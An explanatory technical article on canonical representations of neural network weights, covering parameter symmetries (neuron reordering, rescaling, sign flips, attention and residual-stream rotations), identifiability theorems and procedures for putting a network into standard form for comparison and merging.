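# Canonical representations of neural networks for comparing models, merging them and reproducing findings

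## Why one network can be written in many ways, and the case for a standard form

Many different sets of weights give a neural network exactly the same output for every input. A canonical representation, or canonical form, is the one set that a fixed rule picks from all those that compute the same thing. Without such a rule, two files can hold the same model and have almost no numbers in common. Someone who compares the files number by number will conclude that the models are unrelated, and someone who averages them may get a network that does not work.

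A neural network is a function built from units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results together with another number called a bias, and applies a fixed function, called the activation function, to the sum. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Training adjusts the weights and biases in small steps until the outputs fit a set of examples. Researchers usually count biases as weights, and also call both parameters.

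Training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices. Two runs with different seeds end with different weights, even when the network design and the examples are the same. The weights differ partly because the two networks compute slightly different functions, and partly because different weights can represent the same function.

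### Two networks that are one function

Take a network with one input, two ReLU neurons in a single hidden layer, and one output:

Network 1: f(x) = 2·ReLU(x − 1) + 3·ReLU(−x + 2)

One neuron has incoming weight 1, bias −1 and outgoing weight 2. The other has incoming weight −1, bias 2 and outgoing weight 3. Now take a second network:

Network 2: f(x) = 1·ReLU(−3x + 6) + 4·ReLU(0.5x − 0.5)

Two changes turn Network 1 into Network 2 without changing the output. The first swaps the neurons' positions, which has no effect because the output is the sum of their contributions. The second rescales each neuron. For any positive number c, ReLU(cz) equals c·ReLU(z), so multiplying a neuron's incoming weight and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weight by c leaves its contribution unchanged. With c = 3, 3·ReLU(−x + 2) becomes 1·ReLU(−3x + 6), and with c = 0.5, 2·ReLU(x − 1) becomes 4·ReLU(0.5x −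 0.5). The two networks therefore give the same output for every x. At x = 3, for example, Network 1 gives 2·2 + 3·0 = 4 and Network 2 gives 1·0 + 4·1 = 4.

The two networks' weights, however, are far apart. Written as lists, they are (1, −1, 2, −1, 2, 3) and (−3, 6, 1, 0.5, −0.5, 4), and the straight-line distance between them is about 8.7. A network whose weights are all zero is only about 4.5 from Network 1, even though it outputs zero for every input. By this measure, the all-zero network is more similar to Network 1 than a network that computes exactly the same function.

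Averaging the two lists position by position gives 1.5·ReLU(−x + 2.5) + 3.5·ReLU(−0.25x + 0.75), which is a different function:

| x | Networks 1 and 2 | Their average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6.375 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.625 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 8 | 0 |

The original function falls and then rises again. In each position, averaging mixes a neuron that is active for large x with one that is active for small x, and both mixtures have a negative incoming weight. Neither is active from x = 3 onwards, so the averaged function does not rise again. Putting the neurons of Network 2 back in the order of Network 1 before averaging fixes most of the problem, and the average gives 4.5 at x = 3 instead of the correct 4. At x = 0 it still gives 8 instead of 6, because the scales do not match. Undoing the rescaling as well makes the two lists identical, so averaging them changes nothing.

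### How large the freedom is

A parameter symmetry is a change to a network's weights that leaves its output the same for every input. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) treats this as the strictest of several definitions. Looser ones require only that the loss (the number that measures the network's error) stays the same, or that the output stays the same on part of the data. Applying one parameter symmetry after another is also a symmetry, and each has an inverse that undoes it. The orbit of a network is the set of all weight settings reachable from it by the symmetries under discussion. Networks 1 and 2 lie in the same orbit.

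Reordering neurons is enough to give a network an enormous number of equivalent weight settings. A hidden layer of H neurons has H! possible orders, where H! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to H. In networks with the tanh activation function, an S-shaped curve that is symmetric about zero, flipping the signs of all the weights into and out of a neuron also changes nothing. Such a layer has 2^H·H! equivalent settings, or 3.7 billion for ten neurons (Reed and Marks, 1999, *Neural Smithing*). *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) puts the number of reorderings at about 10^3498 for a network with three layers of 512 neurons, and at about 10^55109 for ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. The paper's upper estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe is 10^82. ReLU networks also have infinitely many rescalings, because the scaling factor can be any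 positive number.

Ordinary training does not favour any one ordering of a layer's neurons over another. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Structural Symmetries* that the usual random starting weights treat all the neurons in a layer alike, and so do the training steps. According to Ainsworth and colleagues, the seed alone determines which of the equivalent settings a run reaches. A neuron's position in its layer therefore carries no information, so neuron 17 in one training run is no more related to neuron 17 in another run than to any other neuron in that layer.

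### What a standard form would have to do, and what it is for

Kutomanov (2026), in *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks*, makes three demands on a canonical form:

- Invariance: it comes out the same for all networks that differ only by known symmetries, chiefly rescaling and reordering.
- Uniqueness: it singles out one representative from the many equivalent settings, or at least a small number of them.
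- Constructive definition: a stated procedure produces it from the weights.

In the two-neuron example, one procedure can meet all three. It divides each neuron's incoming weight and bias by the absolute value of the incoming weight, multiplies the outgoing weight by the same amount, and then lists the neurons from the largest incoming weight to the smallest. This turns Network 2 into Network 1 and leaves Network 1 unchanged.

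A form is canonical only with respect to a list of known symmetries, and for most architectures nobody has shown that the list is complete. *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2026) notes that the known symmetries often fail to account for all the weight changes that preserve the loss. Two networks with the same canonical form are equivalent even if the list is incomplete. But if a symmetry is missing, networks that compute the same function can have different canonical weights, so a difference in form proves a difference in function only when the list is complete.

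The idea is older than deep learning. Robert Hecht-Nielsen described the reordering symmetry in 1990 and asked whether such symmetries were the only ones. Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen (1993), in *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces*, then showed for tanh networks that a small wedge-shaped or cone-shaped region of weight space contains every function the network can compute, and that the rest of the space repeats that region. They were interested in training, where a search confined to one region would not waste time on duplicates. The gain turned out to be modest. Reed and Marks mention a test with simulated annealing, a random search method, in which the restriction cut the search time on a toy problem by about half. But they see no good reason to impose it on the gradient methods that train most networks, because those methods stay in the region where they start anyway.

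Rüger and Ossen (1997) put a network into standard form by flipping the signs of each neuron's weights where needed to make its bias positive, then sorting the neurons by bias. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, pointed out that this procedure can fail when a network has redundant neurons, and gave one that handles them for tanh networks with one hidden layer. Two such networks compute the same function if and only if the new procedure returns the same weights for both.

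Kutomanov argues for reviving the idea because researchers now compare trained networks, merge them and try to reproduce published results. Two models with equal or close weights in canonical form are presumably close in function, but this cannot be inferred from raw weights. Merging combines two trained networks into one, usually by averaging their weights, which requires first finding out which neurons correspond. A shared standard form would put those neurons in the same positions. A team repeating published work will get different weights even with the same architecture and training settings. Without a way to establish that two models are equivalent, or to measure how far apart they are, the team cannot judge objectively whether it has reproduced the result. Kutomanov extends the case to auditing models for regulators and detecting copied models whose owners have disguised the weights.

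The argument is strongest for a copied model disguised only by known symmetries, because the two networks then lie in one orbit. Retrained networks start from different seeds and end as slightly different functions, so they do not share an orbit, and a rule that is exact within an orbit is not guaranteed to work for nearby networks outside it. Kutomanov concedes that simple sorting rules are unstable, since a tiny change in the weights can reverse the order of two neurons with nearly equal sorting values. For networks that are not strictly equivalent, Kutomanov adds a measure of distance to the canonical form. The supporting experiment compares one pair of 32-neuron layers and does not test merging or the repetition of a published finding, so the benefits for those two uses remain a proposal.

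### Four ways of dealing with the freedom

One of several responses is to put each network into canonical form separately. *Sequencing the Neurome* (2024), a study of how to reconstruct a hidden network's weights from its outputs, does this for every layer except the last. It scales each column of weights to length one, flips signs so that the column has a positive sum, and sorts the columns by the sum of their absolute values. The distance between two networks is then the distance between their standardised weights. The scaling step is valid only for piecewise linear activation functions, such as ReLU, and the sign step only for those symmetric around zero, so the procedure has to change with the architecture.

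Alignment rewrites one network, without changing its function, so that its weights or activations (the outputs of its neurons) lie as close as possible to those of another, the reference network. Ainsworth and colleagues align pairs of independently trained networks before averaging them. Unlike a canonical form, alignment does not assume that the two networks share an orbit, so it suits separate training runs. Its result depends on the reference. To avoid privileging any single model, Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, aligns a whole collection to a shared space. The boundary between alignment and canonical forms is blurred. *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025), for example, builds its "canonical representations" by aligning every ReLU network to a single reference and then normalising the scales. This removes the rescaling freedom exactly but the reordering freedom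 only approximately, because the available alignment methods find approximate solutions.

Invariants remove the need to choose a representative. An invariant is a quantity computed from a network that no parameter symmetry changes. In both networks of the two-neuron example, one neuron is active above x = 1 and the other below x = 2. Each neuron's outgoing weight times the size of its incoming weight is also the same in Network 1 as in Network 2: 2·1 = 4·0.5 for the neuron active above 1, and 3·1 = 1·3 for the other. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) derives invariants of this kind for networks with one hidden layer and proves that two ReLU networks are equivalent under the symmetries it catalogues exactly when their invariants agree. Other invariants keep less information about the network.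 *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes models that take another network's weights as input and return a summary that reordering the neurons cannot affect, for use in predicting behaviour or searching a collection of models. Such a summary can be used to compare networks, but if it drops information it cannot help to merge them, because nobody can rebuild a working network from it.

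The remaining option is to remove the freedom before training by designing architectures with fewer symmetries. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) describes networks in which some weights are fixed at the same values in every run, so that the neurons of a layer are no longer interchangeable. The hope is that separately trained copies can then be averaged directly. This doesn't help with networks that already exist, and formally removing a symmetry may not be enough. Bürgin and colleagues show that neurons with different fixed weights can still be capable of the same functions on the data the network receives. For instance, a neuron that receives no signal from one pixel of an image may recover that pixel's brightness from neighbouring pixels that vary with it. Such neurons remain interchangeable in practice despite their different wiring, so the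 same role can still go to different neurons in two runs.

### Three senses of "the same model"

Much confusion about standard forms comes from using "the same model" for different relations. The strictest relation in terms of behaviour is equal function, which means that two networks give identical outputs for every possible input. Networks 1 and 2 have equal function. Canonical forms in the proper sense address this relation.

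Nearly equal function is a looser relation, in which two networks give close outputs, usually on the data they receive, but may differ a great deal elsewhere. Bürgin and colleagues note that real data tend to occupy a small part of the space of possible inputs, which leaves room for many networks that agree there and nowhere else. Two training runs that succeed at the same task typically produce networks related in this way. How closely the networks agree is a matter of degree and depends on the inputs tested, so a yes-or-no check on canonical weights cannot capture it.

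Two networks have the same internal mechanism if they compute the same intermediate quantities and combine them in the same way. In a small enough network, equal function can guarantee this. Farrugia-Roberts cites Sussmann's 1992 proof that if two tanh networks with one hidden layer and no redundant neurons compute the same function, they can differ only by neuron swaps and sign flips. Network 1 has the same mechanism as Network 2, since the two neurons in each compute the same quantities under different labels and scales.

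Redundant neurons break the guarantee, and modern networks typically have many more parameters than their task requires. Theiss and colleagues show this with ReLU networks trained on XOR, the task of reporting whether exactly one of two inputs is on. They describe each network by a table of how similar its hidden activations are for each pair of inputs, a standard tool in neuroscience and machine learning. Training networks with only two neurons produced six distinct solutions in two families, which solved the task by different functions and had nearly uncorrelated tables. The researchers then took a network from one family, added a neuron with an outgoing weight of zero, duplicated it and rescaled both copies. The added neurons contribute nothing to the output, but they made the network's table more like those of the other family. Networks with exactly the same function can therefore have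 nearly uncorrelated tables, and networks with different functions can have highly correlated ones. These are tiny networks and the proofs cover a single hidden layer, but one such case is enough to show that neither equal function nor similar internal activity guarantees the other.

Which relation matters depends on the task. Checking whether one file is a disguised copy of another requires testing for equal function, while comparing models from separate runs requires testing for nearly equal function. Merging also requires nearly equal function, at least when both networks learned the same task, but neurons in matching positions must play roughly matching roles too. The average described above failed even though the two original networks had exactly equal function. Checking an interpretability finding, such as a claim that a certain neuron detects dates, requires equal internal mechanism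 in the part of the network that the claim covers. A retrained network could give the same answers as the original without having such a neuron. Putting both networks into standard form would make the search for that neuron easier to organise, but would not remove differences in mechanism.

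## Listing the weight changes that leave a network's function alone

Putting a network into canonical form or aligning it with another first requires a list of its architecture's parameter symmetries. For a layer of ordinary neurons, the activation function determines the list. Transformers, the design behind current language models, have further symmetries wherever two weight matrices multiply each other with no activation function in between.

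### What passes through an activation function

A layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, adds a bias vector b, and applies the activation function σ to each entry of the resulting vector z. Suppose someone multiplies both W and b by an invertible matrix A, meaning a matrix whose effect another matrix can undo. The layer then outputs σ(Az) instead of σ(z). The next layer can compensate if some invertible matrix B satisfies

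σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every z,

because multiplying the next layer's weights by the inverse of B restores the original function. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, call the set of all such matrices A the intertwiner group of the activation function. They also show how to find B from A. The formula is B = σ(A)σ(I)⁻¹, where σ acts on every entry and I is the identity matrix, and it requires σ(I) to have an inverse.

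For a single neuron, the condition becomes σ(az) = bσ(z). ReLU satisfies it for any positive a, with b = a. A negative a fails because ReLU(az) is then positive for negative z, where ReLU(z) is zero. With tanh, a = −1 works because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). But a = 2 fails because tanh(2z) levels off at the same height as tanh(z), which requires b = 1, and is twice as steep at zero, which requires b = 2. Sine also allows a = −1, but scaling z by any factor other than 1 or −1 changes the wavelength.

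Mixing two neurons also fails. If ReLU(z₁ + z₂) were equal to b₁ReLU(z₁) + b₂ReLU(z₂), then setting z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0 would give b₁ = 1, but setting z₁ = 1 and z₂ = −1 would give b₁ = 0. The matrices that pass through ReLU are therefore reorderings combined with positive rescalings. For tanh and sine, they are reorderings combined with sign flips. GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU that many transformers use, allows only reorderings.

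Godfrey and colleagues tested the rule on a small image classifier. They transformed one layer with either a random reordering and positive rescaling, which the rule permits, or a random rotation, which no adjustment of the next layer's weights can cancel on all inputs. They then froze the network up to that point and trained the later layers for another 50 passes through the data. The network lost much less accuracy after the reordering and rescaling than after the rotation.

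The rule covers only matrix multiplication, so it excludes symmetries that also involve adding a constant. For the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), it yields only reorderings of neurons. But σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), so flipping the signs of a logistic neuron's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged if each bias in the next layer increases by the neuron's old outgoing weight to that unit. In a sine network, adding 2π to a neuron's bias has no effect, and neither does adding π and flipping the signs of its outgoing weights.

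### Attention heads

A transformer represents a text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), each with its own residual stream, the vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Attention heads move information between tokens. Each head has a query matrix W_Q, a key matrix W_K, a value matrix W_V and an output matrix W_O. If the rows of X are the token vectors, the head computes a table of scores XW_Q(XW_K)ᵀ, where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. The softmax function turns each token's scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head uses these weights to average the rows of XW_V, then multiplies the result by W_O.

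The query and key matrices affect the scores only through the product W_QW_Kᵀ. For any invertible matrix R, replacing W_Q with W_QR and W_K with W_KR⁻ᵀ (the inverse of R, transposed) leaves that product alone:

(W_QR)(W_KR⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = W_QRR⁻¹W_Kᵀ = W_QW_Kᵀ

Similarly, W_V S and S⁻¹W_O have the same product as W_V and W_O for any invertible S. *Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment* (Maurya, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of ignoring such changes when averaging weights. If R multiplies by a positive number c, averaging the original matrices with the transformed ones multiplies every score by (1 + c)(1 + 1/c)/4. With c = 10, the scores roughly triple, even though the two heads compute the same function.

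R has k² entries for a head of size k (the length of its query and key vectors), and each entry can vary continuously. In *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, Morrow (2026) calculates that this freedom accounts for 1/(2N) of the attention weights in the usual design, where the sizes of the N heads add up to the width of the residual stream. A layer with 12 heads of size 64 has about 2.36 million attention weights, and changes along 98,304 dimensions of that weight space, or about 4%, have no effect on the output. These dimensions are combinations of weights, so deleting particular weights would not remove them. Reordering the heads also leaves the function unchanged, because the layer adds up their outputs.

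Some biases can also change without altering the network's function. A key bias adds the same amount to all of a query token's attention scores, and softmax ignores a shift common to all its inputs. In Morrow's training runs on a small language model, the gradient of the key bias was numerically zero under every optimiser tried. A value bias does affect the output, but only by adding a constant that the output bias could supply instead. Applying R changes W_Q, and any remaining query bias must change with it.

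### Rotary encoding and shared heads

Attention alone does not account for word order, so transformers need to encode position. Older models add a position vector to each token, which doesn't affect the symmetries because it only changes the layer's input. Rotary position encoding, now widespread, works inside the head, where it splits the k entries of each query and key into k/2 pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The scores then depend on W_QPW_Kᵀ, where P is the rotation for the distance between two tokens.

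Inserting R now gives W_QRPR⁻¹W_Kᵀ, and R cancels only if RP = PR. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) shows that the matrices that meet this condition for every distance are those that rotate and scale each pair separately. That leaves two free numbers per pair, or k per head instead of k². For a head of size 128, the count falls from 16,384 to 128. The value and output matrices keep their full freedom because the encoding does not affect them. The key bias can no longer be changed freely, because its contribution to a score now varies with distance.

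Many models also use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key head and one value head. All the query heads in a group must then use the same R, and their output matrices must use the same S. Morrow uses the dimensions of Llama 2 70B, a language model from Meta with 64 query heads of size 128 in 8 groups. If each query head had its own key head and there were no rotary encoding, the query and key matrices of one layer could vary along 1,048,576 dimensions without changing the network's function. Grouping reduces this to 131,072, and rotary encoding reduces it further to 1,024. Query heads can swap places within a group, and whole groups can swap, but a query head cannot move to another group by itself.

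The feed-forward layers of Llama-style models usually contain SwiGLU neurons, each of which multiplies a gate by a linear sum of the inputs. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) lists rescaling this sum as one of the symmetries of these models. Multiplying the sum's weights by any nonzero factor leaves the network's function unchanged if the neuron's outgoing weights are divided by the same factor. The factor can be negative because no activation function acts on the sum.

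### Rotating the residual stream

The residual stream runs through the whole model, so a change to its coordinates must be applied consistently to every matrix that reads from it or writes to it. A normalisation step sits between the stream and each layer, and its type determines which coordinate changes preserve the network's function.

RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. A rotation preserves that quantity, so rotating before RMSNorm gives the same result as rotating after it. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for storing model weights in four bits, uses this to rotate the stream by any orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) without changing the model's output. RMSNorm usually has a learned scale for each coordinate, and scaling coordinates separately does not commute with rotation, so these scales must first be moved into the weight matrices that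 follow. If a model uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens, that matrix must be split into two separate copies. For a stream of width 4,096, the rotations have about 8.4 million dimensions. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), which introduced RMSNorm, also notes that scaling its input by a positive factor leaves its output unchanged. Multiplying everything written to the stream by one positive number is therefore another symmetry, exact except for the effect of a tiny constant that software adds to avoid dividing by zero.

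LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of the entries. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this singles out the direction in which all entries are equal, which an arbitrary rotation would move. Once the scales are removed, rotations that keep this direction fixed still leave the function unchanged. To allow the other rotations too, *SliceGPT* (2024) converts the model to RMSNorm by subtracting the mean inside each matrix that writes to the stream. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) gives the same conversion as a formula. The converted model computes the same function because every later layer would have subtracted the mean anyway, but after an arbitrary rotation its weights no longer work in the original LayerNorm code.

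Published lists can therefore differ for the same model. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) gives a symmetry group for a complete language model. The paper keeps the normalisation scales where they are, and its group allows reordering the coordinates of the stream but not rotating them. The group also includes renumbering the vocabulary, which preserves the output only if the user renumbers the tokens too.

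### Mixture-of-experts layers

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces one feed-forward network with several, called experts, and a gate that scores them for each token. Softmax turns the scores into weights for combining the experts' outputs. Sparse versions run only the few experts with the highest scores. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, identify two symmetries at the level of whole experts. The first is that experts can be swapped if their gate weights are swapped too. The second is that adding the same vector to every expert's gate weights, or the same number to every gate bias, has no effect because it shifts all the scores equally. Each expert also keeps the symmetries of its own neurons. If the layer runs only one expert and applies softmax to that expert alone, the expert's weight is always one, so multiplying all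 the scores by a positive number also has no effect.

The table collects the symmetries derived so far. A free dimension is a direction in which the weights can vary continuously.

| Part of the network | Changes that preserve the function | Size of the freedom |
|---|---|---|
| H ReLU or leaky ReLU neurons | Reorder; rescale each by a positive number | H! orders, H free dimensions |
| H tanh or logistic neurons | Reorder; flip signs (logistic: also adjust the next bias) | 2^H·H! settings |
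| H sine neurons | Reorder; flip signs; shift biases by multiples of π | Infinitely many separate settings |
| H GELU neurons | Reorder | H! orders |
| H SwiGLU neurons | Reorder; rescale the linear part by any non-zero number | H! orders, H free dimensions |
| N separate attention heads | Reorder | N! orders |
| Query and key matrices, head size k | Any invertible R | k² per head |
| The same with rotary encoding | Rotate and scale each pair of entries | k per head |
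| Value and output matrices, head size k | Any invertible S | k² per head |
| Grouped-query attention | One R and one S for each group | As above, per group instead of per head |
| Residual stream of width d, RMSNorm | Any rotation, after absorbing the scales | d(d − 1)/2 |
| Residual stream of width d, LayerNorm | Rotations that keep the all-equal direction, after absorbing the scales | (d − 1)(d − 2)/2 |
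| Gate over E experts, input width d | Reorder experts; shift all scores equally | E! orders, d + 1 free dimensions |

### Whether the list is complete

An identifiability theorem gives conditions under which a network's function determines its weights, apart from the listed symmetries. Sussmann showed that for a tanh network with one hidden layer and no redundant neurons, the only remaining symmetries are reorderings and sign flips. In 1994 Fefferman extended this result to several hidden layers. Under Fefferman's conditions, the function also determines the number and sizes of the layers. According to Farrugia-Roberts, such results exclude only a set of weight settings that random weights would hit with probability zero.

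ReLU networks are harder. Each neuron switches on where its sum crosses zero. For a neuron in the first layer, the crossing points form a flat surface in the space of inputs, or a straight line if there are two inputs. In later layers the surface bends wherever it meets the surface of an earlier neuron, because that neuron starts or stops contributing there. The bend carries information about the weight between the two neurons. Rolnick and Kording used this in 2020 to recover weights from a network's outputs. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, state the conditions under which the method proves that only reordering and rescaling remain:

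- The surfaces cross cleanly, without special coincidences.
- For every pair of neurons in adjacent layers, the two surfaces meet somewhere.
- Each region where the function is linear corresponds to a single pattern of active neurons.

Other results show that networks with only the standard symmetries exist, without checking a particular network. Phuong and Lampert proved in 2020 that some region of weight space contains such networks if no layer is wider than the one before and every layer except the output has at least two units. Their comparison excludes certain exceptional weight settings. Grigsby and colleagues proved a similar result for networks whose layers are all at least as wide as the input. In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026), Grillo and Montúfar removed the exclusion and covered every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in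 each hidden layer.

The "most" in that title refers to architectures. For each of these, the theorem guarantees a region of weights with no additional symmetries, but it doesn't establish how large the region is or whether training ends up there. In ReLU networks with two or more hidden layers, weights with additional symmetries also fill regions of their own. Grigsby and colleagues estimated that the chance of random starting weights having no additional symmetries falls towards zero as networks get deeper, and rises towards one as the input and the layers get wider together. These estimates are for untrained networks, so they are only a rough guide to trained ones.

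*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) proves that the list above is complete for a single attention layer with rotary encoding, and cites an earlier theorem for attention without it. The matrices must have full rank (none of their k dimensions may be redundant), and the heads must compute different scores. Random weights almost always meet these conditions. The 2025 theorems on mixture-of-experts layers require the experts to be different functions and the gate weights to be sufficiently independent. With sparse gating, these theorems guarantee that matching experts agree on inputs for which the gate selects them, but not on other inputs.

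None of these theorems covers a whole transformer. Tran and colleagues know of no complete list of the symmetries that act across the layers of a deep model, and Wolanowsky and colleagues state that their own list is not the largest possible. One symmetry they leave out multiplies a coordinate's normalisation scale (and its shift, if it has one) by a number and divides the weights applied to that coordinate by the same number.

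Anyone compiling a list can catch false entries by applying each change to a real model and checking that the outputs agree up to rounding error. Missing entries are harder to find. In a small network, one can measure how each output responds to a small change in each weight, over many inputs, and count the independent directions of weight change that affect the outputs. Grillo and Montúfar prove that the largest possible count for the ReLU architectures they cover is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons, because each hidden neuron allows one free rescaling. A network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 512 neurons and 10 outputs has 669,706 parameters, so the count should be 668,682. A lower count means either that there were too few inputs or that the list is missing some change that leaves this network's function alone. The test cannot detect missing reorderings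 or sign flips, because it only covers small, continuous changes to the weights.

### Hidden symmetries and redundant units

Hidden symmetries are symmetries that exist only at particular weight settings. One cause is a neuron that always outputs zero. If a second-layer ReLU neuron has a negative bias and only negative incoming weights, its weighted sum can never be positive, because the first layer's outputs are never negative. Small changes to those weights don't change the network's function, and neither does any change to the neuron's outgoing weights.

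Another cause is a pair of neurons in adjacent layers that are never active together. Take the second-layer neuron

ReLU(ReLU(−x) + w·ReLU(x − 1) − 1)

For every w that is zero or negative, this equals ReLU(−x − 1). When x is above 1, the term with w can only lower a sum that is already negative, and when x is 1 or less, the term is zero. Networks with w = −0.2 and w = −500 therefore compute the same function. Reordering and rescaling cannot turn one into the other, so the standard canonical forms for ReLU networks would treat them as different.

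Such freedom can exist even when the network needs every neuron. In the example, the neuron ReLU(x − 1) may be essential to some other part of the network. Grillo and Montúfar construct regions of weight space where removing any neuron would make the function impossible to represent, but the weights can still vary continuously without changing it, in ways other than the usual rescaling. Pruning a ReLU network to its smallest size therefore doesn't guarantee a unique standard form.

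With one hidden layer of tanh neurons, redundancy does explain all the extra freedom. Farrugia-Roberts lists four ways for a neuron to be redundant. Its outgoing weight may be zero, or its incoming weight may be zero, which makes it a constant that the output bias could supply. It may also have the same incoming weight and bias as another neuron, or exactly the opposite ones. Two neurons with identical incoming weights and biases show the effect:

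2·tanh(x + 1) + 3·tanh(x + 1) = 5·tanh(x + 1)

The outgoing weights 2 and 3 could also be 10 and −5, or any other pair that adds up to 5. If they are 5 and 0, the second neuron no longer contributes, so its incoming weight and bias can take any values. The equivalent settings of a tanh network are isolated points if it has no redundant neurons, but with even one, a path connects any two of them, and the function stays the same all along it. Farrugia-Roberts proves that if half the neurons are enough to compute the function, this path needs at most seven straight segments.

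Exact redundancy has probability zero under random weights, but training does not choose weights at random, and Farrugia-Roberts suggests that it may favour simple solutions with redundant neurons. Near-redundancy also matters. If one of the two neurons computes tanh(1.01x + 1) instead of tanh(x + 1), moving a full unit of outgoing weight from one to the other changes the output by at most about 0.012. Two networks could therefore have very different outgoing weights even though their outputs differ by no more than that. An algorithm that merges only exact duplicates would leave both neurons in place.

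## Putting a single network into standard form, and why small changes upset it

Four steps put a network with one hidden layer into canonical form: remove redundant neurons, fix the scale of each remaining neuron, fix its sign, and sort the neurons. A step can be skipped if the architecture lacks the corresponding symmetry. For example, tanh neurons have no rescaling symmetry, and ReLU neurons have no sign-flip symmetry. Networks that differ only by these symmetries get exactly the same canonical form. But a tiny change in the weights can change the canonical form a lot, and for most of these symmetries no rule for choosing the form can prevent this.

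### Removing redundant neurons

Farrugia-Roberts gives an algorithm for tanh networks with one hidden layer. In the version with one input, a neuron with incoming weight b, bias c and outgoing weight a contributes a·tanh(bx + c) to the output, which also has a bias d of its own. The algorithm looks for a neuron that meets one of the four conditions for redundancy listed earlier, moves its contribution elsewhere, and sets its three numbers to zero:

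- If a is zero, there is no contribution to move.
- If b is zero, the neuron is a constant, and the algorithm adds a·tanh(c) to d.
- If another neuron has the same b and c, the algorithm adds a to that neuron's outgoing weight.
- If another neuron has exactly the opposite b and c, the algorithm subtracts a from that neuron's outgoing weight.

The algorithm repeats this until no neuron meets any of the conditions, because merging two neurons can leave the surviving neuron with an outgoing weight of zero, which makes it redundant too. It then flips signs so that every remaining b is positive, and sorts the neurons from the largest b to the smallest, using c to break ties. The zeroed neurons stay at the end of the list as blanks.

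Take this network with four hidden neurons, one of which has an incoming weight of zero:

f(x) = 2·tanh(x + 1) + 3·tanh(−x − 1) + 4·tanh(0.5) + tanh(−2x + 1)

The constant neuron contributes 1.848, which moves to the output bias. The neurons tanh(x + 1) and tanh(−x − 1) are negatives of each other, so they merge into a single tanh(x + 1) with outgoing weight 2 − 3 = −1. Flipping the signs of the last neuron turns tanh(−2x + 1) into −tanh(2x − 1). The canonical form is −tanh(2x − 1) − tanh(x + 1) + 1.848, followed by two blanks.

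The removal steps never change a network's function, and they stop only when no redundancy remains. Sussmann's theorem then implies that two equivalent networks, once reduced, can differ only in the order and signs of their neurons. The sign and sorting rules remove both differences, so equivalent networks always get the same form.

Trained weights are rarely exactly zero or equal, so a practical version needs a tolerance. It might treat two neurons as duplicates if their weights differ by less than 0.001. Merging them changes the network's function slightly. The cut-off is also sharp, so two neurons that are merged when their weights differ by 0.0009 would stay separate if the difference were 0.0011.

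ReLU networks need different conditions. Two ReLU neurons can be duplicates at different scales, such as ReLU(x + 1) and ReLU(2x + 2), so fixing the scales first makes duplicates easier to find. Opposite ReLU neurons do not merge, because they are active on different sides of their boundary, but they can still allow different networks to compute the same function. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) and ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(−x − 1) − 1 both equal x for every input, but no reordering or rescaling turns one into the other, so the usual procedure gives them different canonical forms.

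In a network with several hidden layers, removing a neuron can leave a neuron in the previous layer with no outgoing connections. The search for redundant neurons therefore has to be repeated across all the layers until it finds none.

### Fixing scales, signs and order

For ReLU neurons, Kutomanov fixes the scale by scaling each neuron's incoming weight vector to length one. If the original length is ρ, the procedure divides the incoming weights and the bias by ρ and multiplies the neuron's outgoing weights by ρ. The next layer's biases stay the same. The procedure does not rescale a neuron whose incoming weights are all zero, because no factor can give them length one. It multiplies the output layer's weights by the factors from the last hidden layer but does not then scale them to length one, because no later layer could compensate.

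After this step, the size of a neuron's bias is the distance from the origin to the flat surface formed by the inputs at which the neuron switches on. The incoming weight vector is perpendicular to that surface.

The two versions of the two-neuron ReLU network described earlier show how scaling and sorting work together. Each bracket gives a neuron's incoming weight, bias and outgoing weight:

| Step | Network 1 | Network 2 |
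|---|---|---|
| Original weights | (1, −1, 2), (−1, 2, 3) | (−3, 6, 1), (0.5, −0.5, 4) |
| Scale incoming weights to length one | (1, −1, 2), (−1, 2, 3) | (−1, 2, 3), (1, −1, 2) |
| Sort, largest incoming weight first | (1, −1, 2), (−1, 2, 3) | (1, −1, 2), (−1, 2, 3) |

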